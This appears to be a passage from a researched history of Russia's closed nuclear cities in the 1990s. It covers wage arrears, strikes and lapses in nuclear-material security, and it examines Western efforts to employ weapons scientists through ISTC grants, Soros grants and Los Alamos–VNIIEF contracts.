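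A few weeks later, on 30 October 1996, Nechai died in his office in Snezhinsk, apparently by suicide. He was about 60, a theoretical physicist and weapons designer who had won the Lenin Prize. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Arms Expert Reportedly Kills Self*, Russian media immediately blamed despair over funding cuts. Boris Murashkin, a physicist at VNIITF, told AIP that "possibly the main reason" was Nechai's pain at facing workers who had gone five months or more without wages. Nikitin also described the constant stress of trying to keep the institute running.

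Accounts of the note he left differ. AIP mentions one to his wife in which he asked to be buried in Snezhinsk. Bunn and colleagues refer to reports of a note in which he wrote that he was ashamed to face his staff and could not go on watching his life's work fall apart. His colleagues agree about the strain he was under, but nobody can be certain of his motives.

On 31 October nuclear scientists called on the government to take urgent steps to fund research institutes, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Scientists Appeal to Russian Government* (1996). The death led the news in Russia, and Grigory Yavlinsky, leader of the liberal Yabloko party, wrote in the New York Times about world-class physicists at the funeral in threadbare jackets and frayed cuffs. The publicity did not lead to reliable funding, and Mikhailov called the following year the worst ever.

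By September 1997 VNIIEF's staff were also owed three months' wages. Kudrik (1997), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, reported that employees in Sarov and several closed cities in the Urals began protests on 16 September. Workers at VNIIEF gathered after work because they had no formal right to strike. Kudrik put the state's wage debt to Sarov at about half a million dollars, which looks much too low because it would be only about $25 per VNIIEF employee.

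### Gardens, second jobs and savings

Households in Sarov grew a good deal of their own food. By August 1994, a new settlement on the road to a neighbouring village had 12,000 garden plots. Sarov had about 80,000 residents, so if most plots belonged to separate families, a large share of households had one. A newspaper editor in the nearby town of Arzamas recalled meeting, in 1992, the head of a very large laboratory who spent his evenings digging potatoes for his family. Gardens also expanded around Snezhinsk during the 1990s.

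Some scientists found other work. Yury Bragin, who had a doctorate in physics and had worked in Sarov for 12 years, commuted out of the closed city in 1994 to run a small brewery. "Science is finished," he told a reporter from The Moscow Times. In Snezhinsk, many of the people who led new firms kept their jobs at VNIITF, even though they might go unpaid for months, and returned to their laboratories full-time when the firms ran out of money.

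Official salaries understate what families lived on. Brock estimates from 1996 tax data that annual income in most of the nuclear cities was about $2,000, and that income from sources other than wages could have doubled it. The estimate is indirect, but such extra income would help explain how people survived months without pay. Foreign contracts and grants also helped some scientists, though in 1996 they supplied less than a tenth of either institute's budget.

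Savings offered more limited protection. By the spring of 1998, many employees of the main weapons institutes had used up what they had saved in the prosperous Soviet years, according to Bunn and colleagues. A family that could manage three months of unpaid wages in 1994 might not have been able to do so four years later.

### How the city governments became tax havens

While the institutes waited for federal money, their city governments could draw on local taxes. The law on closed cities of July 1992 let each city keep the taxes collected inside its boundaries (Kudrik 1998), whereas ordinary Russian cities passed most of their tax receipts to the federal government. The law also allowed favourable tax terms for investment in the closed cities, and the cities used these terms to attract firms from the rest of Russia.

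A firm could register in Sarov or Snezhinsk, carry on operating elsewhere, and pay its taxes to the closed city at a large discount, which in Snezhinsk was 50 per cent. In simplified terms, a firm that owed a million roubles would pay half a million to Snezhinsk and keep the rest. The city gained revenue from a business that might employ nobody there, and the federal treasury lost its share of the original million.

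Sarov asked registered firms to put part of their tax savings into special funds, which paid for start-up loans to private businesses, municipal infrastructure and police protection. More than a hundred firms had registered there by 1998. Bunn and colleagues found that the city government was in far better financial shape than VNIIEF, because the city collected money directly while VNIIEF depended on payments for defence orders that the federal government was failing to make. The managers of Sarov's business fund said that none of its money went to VNIIEF.

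Other cities were more willing to help. In several, the administration gave loans or subsidies to the nuclear enterprise from 1997 to 1999, which Sokova (2008) calls the "off-shore" period in *The Closed Nuclear Cities*. This reversed the Soviet arrangement, in which the enterprise had supported the city. The change was possible partly because the cities now had elected governments and the enterprise director no longer decided everything.

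Brock found that the closed nuclear cities as a group ran budget surpluses in 1996, 1998 and 2000, but relied on direct federal grants much more than ordinary cities did. In 1998 their total spending fell by half. That September the mayor of Zelenogorsk, one of the uranium cities, warned that public employees had not been paid for August and that the city could not buy basic medical supplies. Sarov and Snezhinsk recovered better than most, and by 2000 both had more revenue than before the crisis.

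The Finance Ministry had good reason to dislike the arrangement, because every firm that registered in a closed city took tax revenue from the federal budget, which was also supposed to pay the nuclear workers. The International Monetary Fund, which was lending to Russia, was also pressing the government to collect more tax. On 20 February 1998 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved amendments to end the cities' right to keep their taxes. Officials in Sarov feared that this would raise social tensions and endanger nuclear safety.

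The tax privilege was still in force in the summer of 1998, according to Bunn and colleagues, though it was due to expire at the end of the year. In 1999 Snezhinsk was still keeping the federal taxes paid by local firms. But a firm registered there now had to hold 90 per cent of its property and 70 per cent of its working capital in the city. Firms that existed in Snezhinsk mainly on paper could not easily meet this requirement, and the number of registered firms fell from 400 to 120 in 1998 and 1999.

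The full exemption ended in 2000 under President Vladimir Putin. Value added tax, one of the largest taxes and one of the easiest to collect, then went to Moscow, and the cities got part of it back as subsidies. *Steps Taken by the Sarov City Administration and Most Important Organizations* (Aleksandr Belugin, Dyakova and colleagues, 2002) reports that in 2001 Sarov could still offer a 90 per cent cut in profits tax and a full exemption from property tax. These discounts applied only to the city's own share of each tax, so they were worth much less to a firm from outside.

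### The strikes of 1998

Sources disagree about how far behind wages had fallen by 1998. Bunn and colleagues write that by spring many people at the main weapons institutes had gone more than seven months without pay. Harris, who attended the July workshop that included a visit to Sarov, reported delays there of up to three months. Three months fits the earlier reports from Sarov better. The longer figure may reflect conditions at other institutes, since VNIITF had longer delays than VNIIEF in 1996.

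In July about 4,000 workers at VNIIEF, roughly a fifth of the staff, threatened to strike. They demanded their back wages and a 50 per cent pay rise, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Workers of Federal Nuclear Center Threaten to Go on Strike*, which described this as the centre's first strike call. Harris had heard that protest strikes were "not uncommon" in Sarov, but he may have meant gatherings like the one in September 1997. The strike committee promised to follow safety procedures throughout, and defence workers in Snezhinsk planned a sympathy strike. Thousands of VNIIEF workers went on strike on 23 July.

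Within weeks Russia was in a financial crisis, and the government had even less to give them. In early September Yevgeny Adamov, who had succeeded Mikhailov as minister, told protesting workers that the government owed Minatom over $170 million and had paid it nothing in two months, according to a memo by Matthew Bunn for Harvard's Belfer Center. Bunn adds that some 47,000 unpaid nuclear workers joined protests around the country. The protests began in Sarov and Snezhinsk, and about 100 scientists then picketed the ministry in Moscow. The nuclear workers' union threatened to strike indefinitely if a one-hour strike did not produce the money, Bellona (1998) reported.

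The union claimed over $421 million in back pay, far more than the $170 million debt Adamov had mentioned. The exchange rate probably explains much of the difference. Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Workers Picket Over Wages, Funding* puts the state's debt to Minatom at more than 3 trillion old roubles (3 billion after Russia removed three zeros from its currency in January 1998), including 2.7 trillion for defence orders. At the exchange rate before the August devaluation, the debt for defence orders was worth a little over $420 million, so the union's figure may be everything the state owed for those orders, of which wages were only a part. At the much weaker rate of early September, the whole debt was worth close to Adamov's figure.

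The strikes did not clear the arrears. On 19 November about 3,000 workers at VNIITF, more than a quarter of the staff, held a one-day strike of their own. They complained of "constant undernourishment", poor medical care and being unable to buy their children clothes and shoes. Strikers had little leverage over a government that had run out of cash. The directors mostly agreed with the strikers but had nothing to offer them.

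Arrears also weakened the protection of nuclear material, since fences and alarms were of limited use when sites could not pay their guards or electricity bills. In his memo Bunn listed sites where guards had left their posts to look for food or were reluctant to patrol because they had no winter uniforms. At some facilities alarms and cameras had stopped working after the electricity company cut off supply for non-payment. An institute in Moscow left 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for several bombs, in an unguarded building because it could not afford $200 a month for a guard. These were the worst cases Bunn could find, so they do not show how a typical site was protected. He published a shorter version as "Some Horror Stories Since July". In Sarov itself, two men were caught trying to steal 9.5 kilograms of uranium in August 1994, but it was uranium-238, which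 cannot fuel a bomb as enriched uranium can.

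## Research grants through the International Science and Technology Center, from 1992

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) began funding research in 1994, two years after Baker and Yeltsin announced it. By then, staff in Sarov and Snezhinsk were waiting weeks for their wages. The Moscow-based centre used American, European and Japanese money to hire weapons scientists for civilian research, one project at a time. By 2001, the ISTC and a smaller sister centre in Ukraine had employed about 21,000 senior weapons scientists, most of them part-time.

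### The founding agreement

Germany was the first Western country to propose an international programme of this kind, in 1991, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). The European Community soon replaced Germany in the talks, and Japan joined. On 27 November 1992 the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities, which counted as one party, signed the *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center*, which the National Academies Press reprints. The Center's main objective was to give weapons scientists and engineers opportunities "to redirect their talents to peaceful activities". Its wider aims included helping the former Soviet states move to a market economy and bringing their scientists into the international research community.

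Under the agreement, no project could go ahead without the written consent of the state where the work would take place. Once that state had agreed, the funders alone decided, and they had to be unanimous. Russia could therefore keep any of its institutes out of the programme, but it could not make the funders pay for anything. Each funder chose which projects its own money would support, instead of paying into a common pool. Any party could leave on six months' notice, and Russia eventually did.

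### Why the centre did not open until 1994

The talks took nine months, and another fifteen months passed between the signing and the centre's opening. The Russian parliament was the main cause of the second delay. The United States and Japan had completed their internal approvals before they signed, but Russia still needed its parliament, the Supreme Soviet, to ratify the agreement. As many as five parliamentary committees took part in the debate. The National Research Council lists the opponents' main objections:

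- Diplomatic status for the centre's staff would let them spy without fear of punishment.
- Special rights to exchange currency would encourage illegal dealing.
- Russian inventions would have too little protection.
- Auditors would get into highly sensitive sites.

The last objection had some basis, because auditors at VNIIEF later had to inspect work in classified areas, where the institute kept key equipment.

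The parties dealt with many of these complaints in the centre's draft statute, which they approved in February 1993. Opponents then pointed out that the statute could change without parliament's approval, and the government promised to consult parliament first. But Yeltsin dissolved the Supreme Soviet in the autumn of 1993, during a much larger political crisis, before it had ratified the agreement.

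The four parties got round the problem on 27 December 1993 by signing a protocol that applied the agreement provisionally. It took effect on 2 March 1994, according to CORDIS's *Protocol on the establishment of an International Science and Technology Centre*, and the governing board adopted the statute two weeks later. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* still describes the agreement as provisional, pending ratification by the new parliament, the State Duma. The parties could perhaps have applied the agreement provisionally a year earlier, but opponents already suspected foreign interference in Russian security, and bypassing them during the debate would probably have increased their suspicion.

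### One grant from proposal to audit

One of the ISTC's projects in Sarov used a laser to find leaks in gas pipelines. The researchers compared how much light the air absorbed at two wavelengths, and they hoped to sell the technique to Gazprom, the Russian gas company. Such a team had to take its idea through several stages before anyone was paid. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit of the State Department's oversight of the two science centres, describes the procedure for American-funded projects.

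The scientists first wrote a proposal with a detailed workplan. Most had never competed for research money, because Soviet institutes received block funding from above, so ISTC staff spent a good deal of time helping them. The institute then sent the proposal to the Russian government, which had to approve it and certify that the senior members of the team had weapons expertise. Certification was meant to keep the money from going to scientists who had no dangerous knowledge to sell. Government approval let Russia protect its secrets, but it also committed the state and the institute to admitting auditors later.

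This stage depended heavily on trust because the State Department could not independently verify anyone's weapons experience, and the Russian government had an interest in bringing foreign money to its institutes. The government could also withhold people the funders badly wanted to reach. Four biological weapons institutes under the Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal.

ISTC staff checked that the proposal was complete and sent it to the funders. In Washington it went through three reviews:

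- **Policy.** Officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy looked for conflicts with American policy. They could turn down an institute that was working with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field, for example.
- **Science.** Advisers consulted two or three American specialists on the merit of the work, to avoid paying for research that had no value. They also checked that the team included enough weapons scientists. In 1996 the United States required 60 per cent of a project's staff to have weapons experience. By 2001 reviewers recommended rejection if fewer than half of the scientists were senior weapons scientists.
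- **Proliferation.** Reviewers looked for military uses of the research. They rejected a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also considered whether a grant might keep a weapons institute going that would otherwise have shrunk.

Many proposals passed all three reviews but received no funding. Before the governing board's meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals for the Moscow centre, found that 92 met its criteria, and funded 31. It preferred projects with strong science and many senior scientists, but it might support a weaker project at an institute it was particularly worried about.

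ISTC staff then worked with the successful team on a project agreement. The State Department sometimes insisted on an American collaborator, extra oversight or more travel to the West. The funders owed nothing until the centre's executive director signed the agreement.

The centre paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts after checking their team's quarterly financial report. The institute could claim no more than 10 per cent of the project's cost for overheads such as heating and electricity. Direct payment was a way around the institutes' habit of sharing scarce money among all their staff. The National Research Council found that income from an ordinary contract or grant rarely raised anyone's salary, because directors used it to pay wages that were already several months late. Even with direct payment, a director could still cut a grant holder's normal salary to keep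 pay roughly equal.

The center's founding agreement exempted the grants from tax on the scientists' income and the institutes' profits, and equipment entered Russia free of customs duty. Without these exemptions, part of the money would have gone to the Russian treasury, which was failing to pay the same scientists.

During a project, specialists and accountants from the centre spent at least one day at the institute. They interviewed scientists confidentially, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at the results to catch false claims. American government auditors separately checked, among other things, whether the weapons scientists named in the proposal were doing the work. They carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000 and brought technical experts to just over half of them.

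Most of the faults they found were small. The worst case known to the Ukrainian centre was a scientist who charged for days he had spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. Some scientists recorded the number of days budgeted instead of the days they worked, though many had probably worked longer. At one Russian institute, however, technical auditors found that some people could not show they had worked the hours they charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem. Auditors also had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which gave a dishonest team time to prepare.

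### What the money bought in 1998

In 1998 the ISTC was spending about $10 million a year in the closed nuclear cities and supporting about 1,000 scientists there, mainly in Sarov and Snezhinsk, according to Bunn and colleagues. That is about $10,000 a year per scientist, including equipment, travel and overheads.

The scientists received much less than $10,000. GAO reports that senior weapons scientists earned $20 to $22 a day from the centres in about 2000 and could claim at most 220 days a year, so even a full-time scientist would have received about $4,600. Overheads could take up to $1,000 more, and the rest presumably paid for equipment, travel and technicians not included in the count of scientists. GAO also found that pay took up most of a typical project's budget, which does not fit these figures perfectly. Pay rates or the method of counting people may have been different in 1998.

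These were still large sums by Russian standards. In the mid-1990s a mid-level researcher typically earned about $100 a month, or $1,200 a year. A scientist who spent 100 days on an ISTC project at the later daily rate would have earned another $2,100, free of tax, nearly tripling their income if the institute kept paying their full salary. In Sarov and Snezhinsk salaries often came months late, so the grant may have been the only money a family could rely on.

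The programme was small compared with the number of people who might have had weapons skills to sell. The table applies the $10,000 figure to the larger groups that worried foreign governments. The estimate for core weapons researchers came from the ISTC and covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Russia.

| Group | People | Cost per year at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists the ISTC supported in the nuclear cities, 1998 | 1,000 | $10 million |
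| People able to design a nuclear weapon, 1992 estimates | about 2,000 | $20 million |
| Core weapons researchers in Russia | 10,000–20,000 | $100–200 million |
| Staff of the key facilities in the ten nuclear cities | 130,000 | $1.3 billion |

The funders could have afforded to support every warhead designer, even at $10,000 each. But they selected projects rather than individuals, and they relied on the Russian government to identify who had weapons expertise. Russia was unlikely to give foreign governments a list of its best warhead designers. The funders also wanted to reach as many institutes as possible.

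ISTC support was spread thinly even at Sarov, where it was greatest. When members of the National Research Council's committee visited in November 1995, ISTC grants were paying about 1,200 scientists, or about one in seventeen of VNIIEF's staff, for roughly half their time. Nobody outside Russia could say how many of the 1,200 were designers. The committee believed that the scientists came from the weapons field but admitted that this was hard to verify.

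The nuclear cities probably received only about a quarter of the ISTC's money. From 1994 to March 2001, funders provided $283 million for projects at the Moscow centre, roughly $40 million a year. The United States supplied 45 per cent of this and the European Union 35 per cent. Much of the centre's other work took place at institutes in open cities, and it also funded specialists in missiles and in chemical and biological weapons. This makes sense if the aim was to reduce every kind of proliferation. A missile engineer in an open city could also meet a foreign buyer more easily than a designer in Sarov.

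### The sister centre in Ukraine

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States signed a separate agreement in 1993 to create the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine. The National Research Council's *Agreement To Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996) opens with the same aim of preventing the spread of weapons expertise. The centre, in Kiev, began funding projects in 1995 and used almost the same procedures as the ISTC. The European Union became a member in 1998, after Sweden had joined the Union. The centre also served scientists in Georgia and Uzbekistan.

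The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine was much smaller than the ISTC, with $45 million for projects up to March 2001, and it depended more on one funder, the United States, which provided 72 per cent of the money. A grant paid for more work in Ukraine, where the average worker earned about $2 a day, half the Russian figure. All three Kiev institutes that GAO visited had worked on both nuclear weapons and missiles, so there was good reason to include Ukraine even though both Soviet warhead design institutes were in Russia.

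The two centres were still expanding in late 2001, when a State Department witness told the U.S. Senate that Tajikistan, Azerbaijan and Moldova were joining one or the other. The department's wider programme for redirecting weapons experts still had $52 million to $56 million a year between 2007 and 2009, according to *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, a White House budget review.

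### What the 1996 assessment found

By March 1996 the ISTC had supported about 12,500 people on 236 projects in five countries. The National Research Council's committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists with ISTC grants. It concluded that the centre had met its main objective of providing civilian work for weapons scientists, and that the work was meaningful. Scientists valued the grants partly because international reviewers had judged their proposals. One grant holder said the ISTC was "not corrupt", unlike many institutions in Russia.

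The committee was less satisfied with the centre's other results, and saw only limited success in the transition to a market economy. A team in Sarov had orders for about 150 miniature piezoelectric devices, which could serve as motion sensors or spark plugs. It thought it could sell tens of thousands, but it had no factory to make them and no American contacts. Western collaborators often did little after endorsing a proposal, and might visit once a year. The committee thought this mattered for security because scientists with active Western colleagues would be less likely to accept offers from hostile governments.

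It also thought that the ISTC was neglecting biological and chemical weapons, since only 7 per cent of the people it funded had worked on them. At a biological institute in Obolensk, south of Moscow, half the staff had left since 1990, including many of the best scientists. Those who remained did not know, or would not say, where the others had gone.

The committee relied mainly on what directors and grant holders told it, and both groups wanted the money to continue. Their gratitude was probably sincere, but it does not show what they would have done without a grant. The committee also did not compare grant holders with similar scientists who had been refused grants.

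The National Research Council's comments on Sarov make the ISTC's effect even harder to judge. Its committee thought tight controls and the city's remoteness had made foreign recruitment less of a danger there than elsewhere, although it sensed growing discontent. VNIIEF and VNIITF had received the most ISTC grants, so much of the money went to people who knew a great deal but had few chances to sell their knowledge. This was still a sensible use of the money, because one sale by a warhead designer could do more harm than many sales by others. The council warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave Western bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could cause damage, and it accepted that the ISTC could not prevent determined espionage by itself.

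### What the 2001 audit found

GAO took on a narrower task than the committee. It examined how the State Department chose projects and checked that scientists were doing the work. Between December 2000 and April 2001, its auditors visited both centres and examined 35 projects at nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine. They found that the centres were following their monitoring procedures and correcting faults found by audits. None of the nine institutes was in a closed nuclear city, so their findings are only indirect evidence about the projects in Sarov and Snezhinsk.

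By the end of 2000, the United States had funded 590 projects, which employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists. GAO could not say what share of the target group this was, because estimates of the number of senior weapons scientists at the Soviet collapse ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. On those estimates, the United States had funded between about 13 and 32 per cent of them, and all donors together had funded 21,000, or between 28 and 70 per cent. The State Department thought the donors had reached about half, but its evidence was anecdotal.

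GAO found that about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000. Nearly half of them spent 50 days or fewer on the projects that year, three-quarters spent 100 days or fewer, and only 207 spent 200 days or more. The midpoints of GAO's ranges give an average of about 70 days, or about a third of a working year, so the 6,500 people did roughly the work of 2,000 full-time scientists. Directors and researchers had described a higher share, half of their working time, to the committee in 1996. Some of these scientists may also have worked on projects for other donors, which GAO did not count.

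Part-time grants spread the money among more people, and the committee had thought them desirable because even a few months of work could bring a scientist into contact with foreign colleagues. But they left most scientists with plenty of time for other work. The centres had no right to know what a scientist did on the remaining days or after the project ended, and could not find out who else was paying the scientist. Scientists could also continue doing weapons research for Russia, and critics complained that the grants were subsidising it.

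Neither the committee nor GAO could measure how many sales of knowledge the grants had prevented. Such sales are rare and secret, and nobody knew how many scientists would have sold something without help. In testimony later in 2001, GAO acknowledged "inherent difficulties" in assessing how American aid affected scientists' motivations. The State Department's improvement plans did not include a review of ways to monitor scientists' attitudes to proliferation until 2005, eleven years after the first grants.

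### What the Soros grants did for open science

The evidence about the effect of grants is much better for Soviet scientists who did not work on weapons. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to support former Soviet scientists through a new body, the International Science Foundation. In 1993 its first programme paid more than 28,000 scientists $500 each, about a year's salary at the time. The foundation made the payments only four months after the programme was announced, because it needed no treaty and used a very simple test. Applicants had to have published at least three articles in listed journals since 1988. They also signed a statement that they intended to spend most of 1993 on research, but nobody checked whether they did.

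In *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), the economist Ina Ganguli estimated the effect of the grants by comparing scientists on either side of the publication cutoff. Comparing all scientists with and without grants would have been misleading, because the more productive ones were more likely to qualify and would probably have published more anyway.

Her 2011 working paper of the same title uses two imaginary Moscow physicists of about the same age to explain the comparison. Both published two articles in 1992. One qualified for the grant because of an earlier article published in 1988, while the other's earlier article came out in 1987, too early to qualify. A one-year difference in the date of an old article should have little effect on a scientist's later career, so any clear difference between the two after 1993 probably comes from the grant.

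The rule did not separate the two groups perfectly, because some eligible scientists never applied and some of Ganguli's publication records contained errors. Crossing the 1988 line raised the share of scientists who received a grant by only about 15 percentage points. From 1994 to 1997, scientists just above the line published about 0.4 more articles on average than those just below it. If 15 extra grants for every 100 scientists produced 40 extra articles, each grant produced between two and three. Ganguli's full statistical estimate is somewhat lower, at 1.9 extra articles per grant. Scientists who just missed the cutoff averaged 1.7 articles, so by this estimate a grant more than doubled a scientist's output.

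The effects lasted well beyond the year that the money covered. Between 1998 and 2002 a grant led to another 2.9 articles, compared with an average of 1.9. It also raised the chance that a scientist was still publishing in those years, which Ganguli uses as her measure of staying in science, by 40 percentage points from a base of about 50 per cent. She estimates that the foundation paid about $100 for each extra article by scientists near the cutoff. Studies in richer countries usually find that a single grant makes little difference, because a scientist who is refused can apply elsewhere, which was often impossible in Russia in 1993.

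The $500 grants helped keep scientists in research outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and the money went further. In Moscow, the grants made no clear difference to whether scientists stayed in research, but they reduced emigration among those who did. A second type of grant, $1,000 for the research teams of the highest-ranked applicants, was also meant to keep scientists at home, but it seems to have made it easier for team leaders to emigrate, probably by keeping them productive enough to attract foreign employers.

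### Why weapons scientists may have responded differently

The results for scientists outside Moscow are encouraging for the closed cities, where other jobs and funding were also scarce. A dollar grant probably mattered at least as much to a physicist in Snezhinsk who had not been paid for five months. But there are several reasons not to apply Ganguli's figures directly to weapons staff.

Her sample consists of basic researchers who published in open journals, mostly at institutes of the Academy of Sciences or similar bodies. Much of a warhead designer's work was secret, so many designers could not have met the publication rule. Her estimates also apply to scientists who narrowly qualified or narrowly missed, and the leading designers may have behaved differently.

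Foreign money paid for about half of Russian basic science in 1995, according to an estimate by a former head of the country's basic research fund that appears in Dezhina and Graham (2002), *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*. At the weapons institutes VNIIEF and VNIITF, the foreign share was less than a tenth. Housing and travel restrictions also made it harder for weapons staff to leave than for other scientists, so a grant may have had less effect on whether they stayed.

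The biggest difference is that the Soros grants were meant to save Soviet science, while the ISTC's main purpose was to stop the sale of weapons knowledge. A scientist who stayed in research and published more was a good result for the Soros grants, but he could still secretly advise a foreign government. An average effect across thousands of people is also weak evidence about the one or two who might do so. But a designer who left physics for a well-paid job in a Russian bank would have counted as a loss in Ganguli's study, even though he would have had much less reason to sell what he knew. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that in 1992 and 1993 about ten Russian scientists left for other work inside the country for every one who went abroad.

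## Contracts between weapons laboratories and the purchase of Russian uranium, 1992-1998

In 1993, while the ISTC was still waiting for the Russian parliament's approval, the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which had designed the first American atomic bombs, began paying VNIIEF for help with physics experiments. The first contracts were very small, but the people who arranged them went on to start a much larger programme to protect Russian plutonium and enriched uranium. A separate agreement, under which the United States bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, brought in more money than all the grants and contracts together.

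### The exchange of visits in 1992

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to show that a treaty limiting such tests could be verified. Some already knew each other's research. Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round-table discussion among Los Alamos staff, describes Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of VNIIEF, who both used explosives to create very strong magnetic fields. Fowler had known of Pavlovskii's work for seventeen years before they met in 1982. In 1989 Pavlovskii wrote to propose a joint programme, but Fowler had no way to respond.

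The US government took little interest in such offers until it began to worry about a brain drain. On 16 December 1991, four days after Bush signed the Nunn-Lugar law, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked the heads of his department's laboratories how to keep Soviet weapons scientists at home. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, suggested asking the Russian directors. Two of them, Belugin of VNIIEF and Nechai of VNIITF, came to the United States in February 1992, and two weeks later Hecker and five colleagues landed in Sarov.

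The visitors then went to Snezhinsk, where the two sides spent a day drafting a list of problems to work on together, including the safety of nuclear weapons, the theft of nuclear material and the spread of weapons knowledge. Hecker writes in *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs* that the Americans later heard that White House security staff had declared the document did not exist and thrown it in the waste paper basket. Watkins approved cooperation in basic science only. Everything else had to go through the slower process that governed Nunn-Lugar aid.

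### Two contracts for $100,000

By June 1992 the Russians were losing patience. Belugin told Steve Younger, who managed the Los Alamos side of the work, that Americans "talk, talk, talk but never do anything", and that this would be his last visit unless it produced something substantive. By the end of the week the two sides had agreed on two experiments.

Los Alamos paid $100,000 for a test in Sarov of a three-metre-tall generator designed by Vladimir Chernyshev of VNIIEF. The generator's explosive charge compressed a magnetic field, which turned part of the energy of the blast into a huge pulse of electric current. Los Alamos paid another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's smaller generators, which VNIIEF supplied so that the two teams could measure at Los Alamos how strong a magnetic field certain superconductors would withstand. This was good value, since Los Alamos had spent almost $300,000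 in the early 1980s copying one of Pavlovskii's designs.

The Energy Department supplied no money, so Hecker used a research fund that he controlled. VNIIEF got paid only when it delivered the work, which made it harder for critics to claim that an advance had gone missing. The Russians complained that the price was too low, but settled after the Americans asked where the other buyers were. *Russian-American Collaborations* (Younger 1993) dates the signing to the week of 11 November 1992, though Younger later remembered it as October.

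The teams carried out the Sarov test in September 1993, and Russian scientists then travelled to Los Alamos for the second set of experiments. *When science brought Americans and Russians together*, from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, reports that FedEx delivered a Russian explosive device to the United States that year, the first to reach American soil.

These sums could not support an institute. At a typical Russian researcher's pay, $200,000 would have covered about 170 of VNIIEF's roughly 20,000 staff for a year. Unlike the ISTC, Los Alamos paid the institute instead of individual scientists and did not track how the institute spent the money. Some of it may well have gone towards late wages for people who did not work on the experiments.

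In January 1994 the two laboratories signed a general contract worth up to $2 million, which let them start each new project with a two-page order. Los Alamos expected to send about $550,000 to Russia in 1996. *Science Collaboration*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, counts more than 25 rounds of joint experiments in this field and over 400 papers.

### Why the scientists wanted this work

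The experiments used skills that weapons scientists already had and were proud of. Younger remarked that nobody was going to turn a designer of thermonuclear weapons into a designer of bicycles. He and a colleague saw the joint projects as a halfway house where these scientists could apply their knowledge to open research until Russia could pay for it.

The Russians also wanted the Americans to treat them as equals. During the visit to Los Alamos, Pavlovskii insisted that they did not want welfare, much as Avrorin had refused payment for doing nothing. They expected a partnership with Los Alamos to give them more credibility with their own government, which decided most of their funding. Belugin and his deputy chief scientist, Yuri Trutnev, at first saw the ISTC as nearly worthless by comparison. They were willing to discuss sensitive subjects with the other nuclear superpower, but not with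 a wider group of countries. VNIIEF did later accept ISTC grants.

Lev Ryabev, who had directed VNIIEF in the 1970s and was first deputy minister at Minatom from 1993 to 2002, described the benefits of the cooperation much as Hecker (2023) did. In *A Conversation with Lev Dmitrievich Ryabev*, he called it a "relief valve" and said that scientists need to know how specialists elsewhere judge their work, and that people who had spent decades in secrecy could now travel, publish and compare results.

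But the Russians also badly needed money. Younger met scientists in Sarov facing financial catastrophe, and gave the example of parents who could not buy insulin for a diabetic child. In August 1993 Belugin told him privately that the institute was getting desperate and that if America did not help, "we are going to have to do something else". Younger passed this on to Senator Pete Domenici, who used it to argue for a programme of commercial projects run by the American laboratories.

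### From physics to the control of plutonium

Hecker's own priority from the beginning was securing plutonium and enriched uranium. During the 1992 visit he asked his hosts how they would find out, within a couple of hours, whether all their plutonium was still there, and nobody answered.

The Soviet system had relied on fences, guards and severe punishment, and was good at keeping outsiders away but much worse at detecting theft by employees. The plants kept many paper records, but nobody checked them against what was in the stores. Ron Augustson, who worked on the problem for Los Alamos, learned that plants with a good production process set surplus plutonium aside in case they needed it later, and sometimes lost track of where it was. One of VNIIEF's chief designers said that the country had managed without strict accounting because it had closed borders and a disciplined military, and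 that it no longer had either.

Official talks under the Nunn-Lugar programme made almost no progress on this subject between 1992 and early 1994. Russian negotiators would not admit to a weakness, and the Pentagon wanted to spend all its money on American goods and services, which left nothing to pay Russian workers. In April 1994, Under Secretary of Energy Charles Curtis asked Hecker what he wanted to do, a day after Congress had criticised Curtis over reported thefts of nuclear material. Hecker asked for $2 million to work directly with VNIIEF.

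Younger telephoned Ilkayev, then one of VNIIEF's senior managers, and Russian approval came within a weekend. In June Hecker and Belugin signed the first six contracts. On that trip Hecker asked Belugin how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin first said it couldn't happen, then admitted it was "a problem."

By January 1995 VNIIEF had a working demonstration of the material protection, control and accounting programme for other institutes to copy. Instruments sent data to central computers, which raised an alarm if they detected an unauthorised change. Half of the equipment was Russian. The programme then spread to other sites. One of the first was the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where the Americans had found an unarmed guard at a reactor that held a lot of highly enriched uranium.

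Funding grew quickly. *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011) gives figures for the Pentagon and the Energy Department that add up to about $41 million in 1995 and $99 million in 1996. Bunn and colleagues put the 1998 budget at $137 million and report that the programme spent $10 million to $20 million on labour and equipment in the nuclear cities in 1997. If the 1997 total was between the 1996 and 1998 figures, the cities received between 7 and 20 per cent of it. Much of the rest presumably went to sites outside the cities and to American laboratories and suppliers. Even so, the programme was spending at least as much in the cities as the ISTC was.

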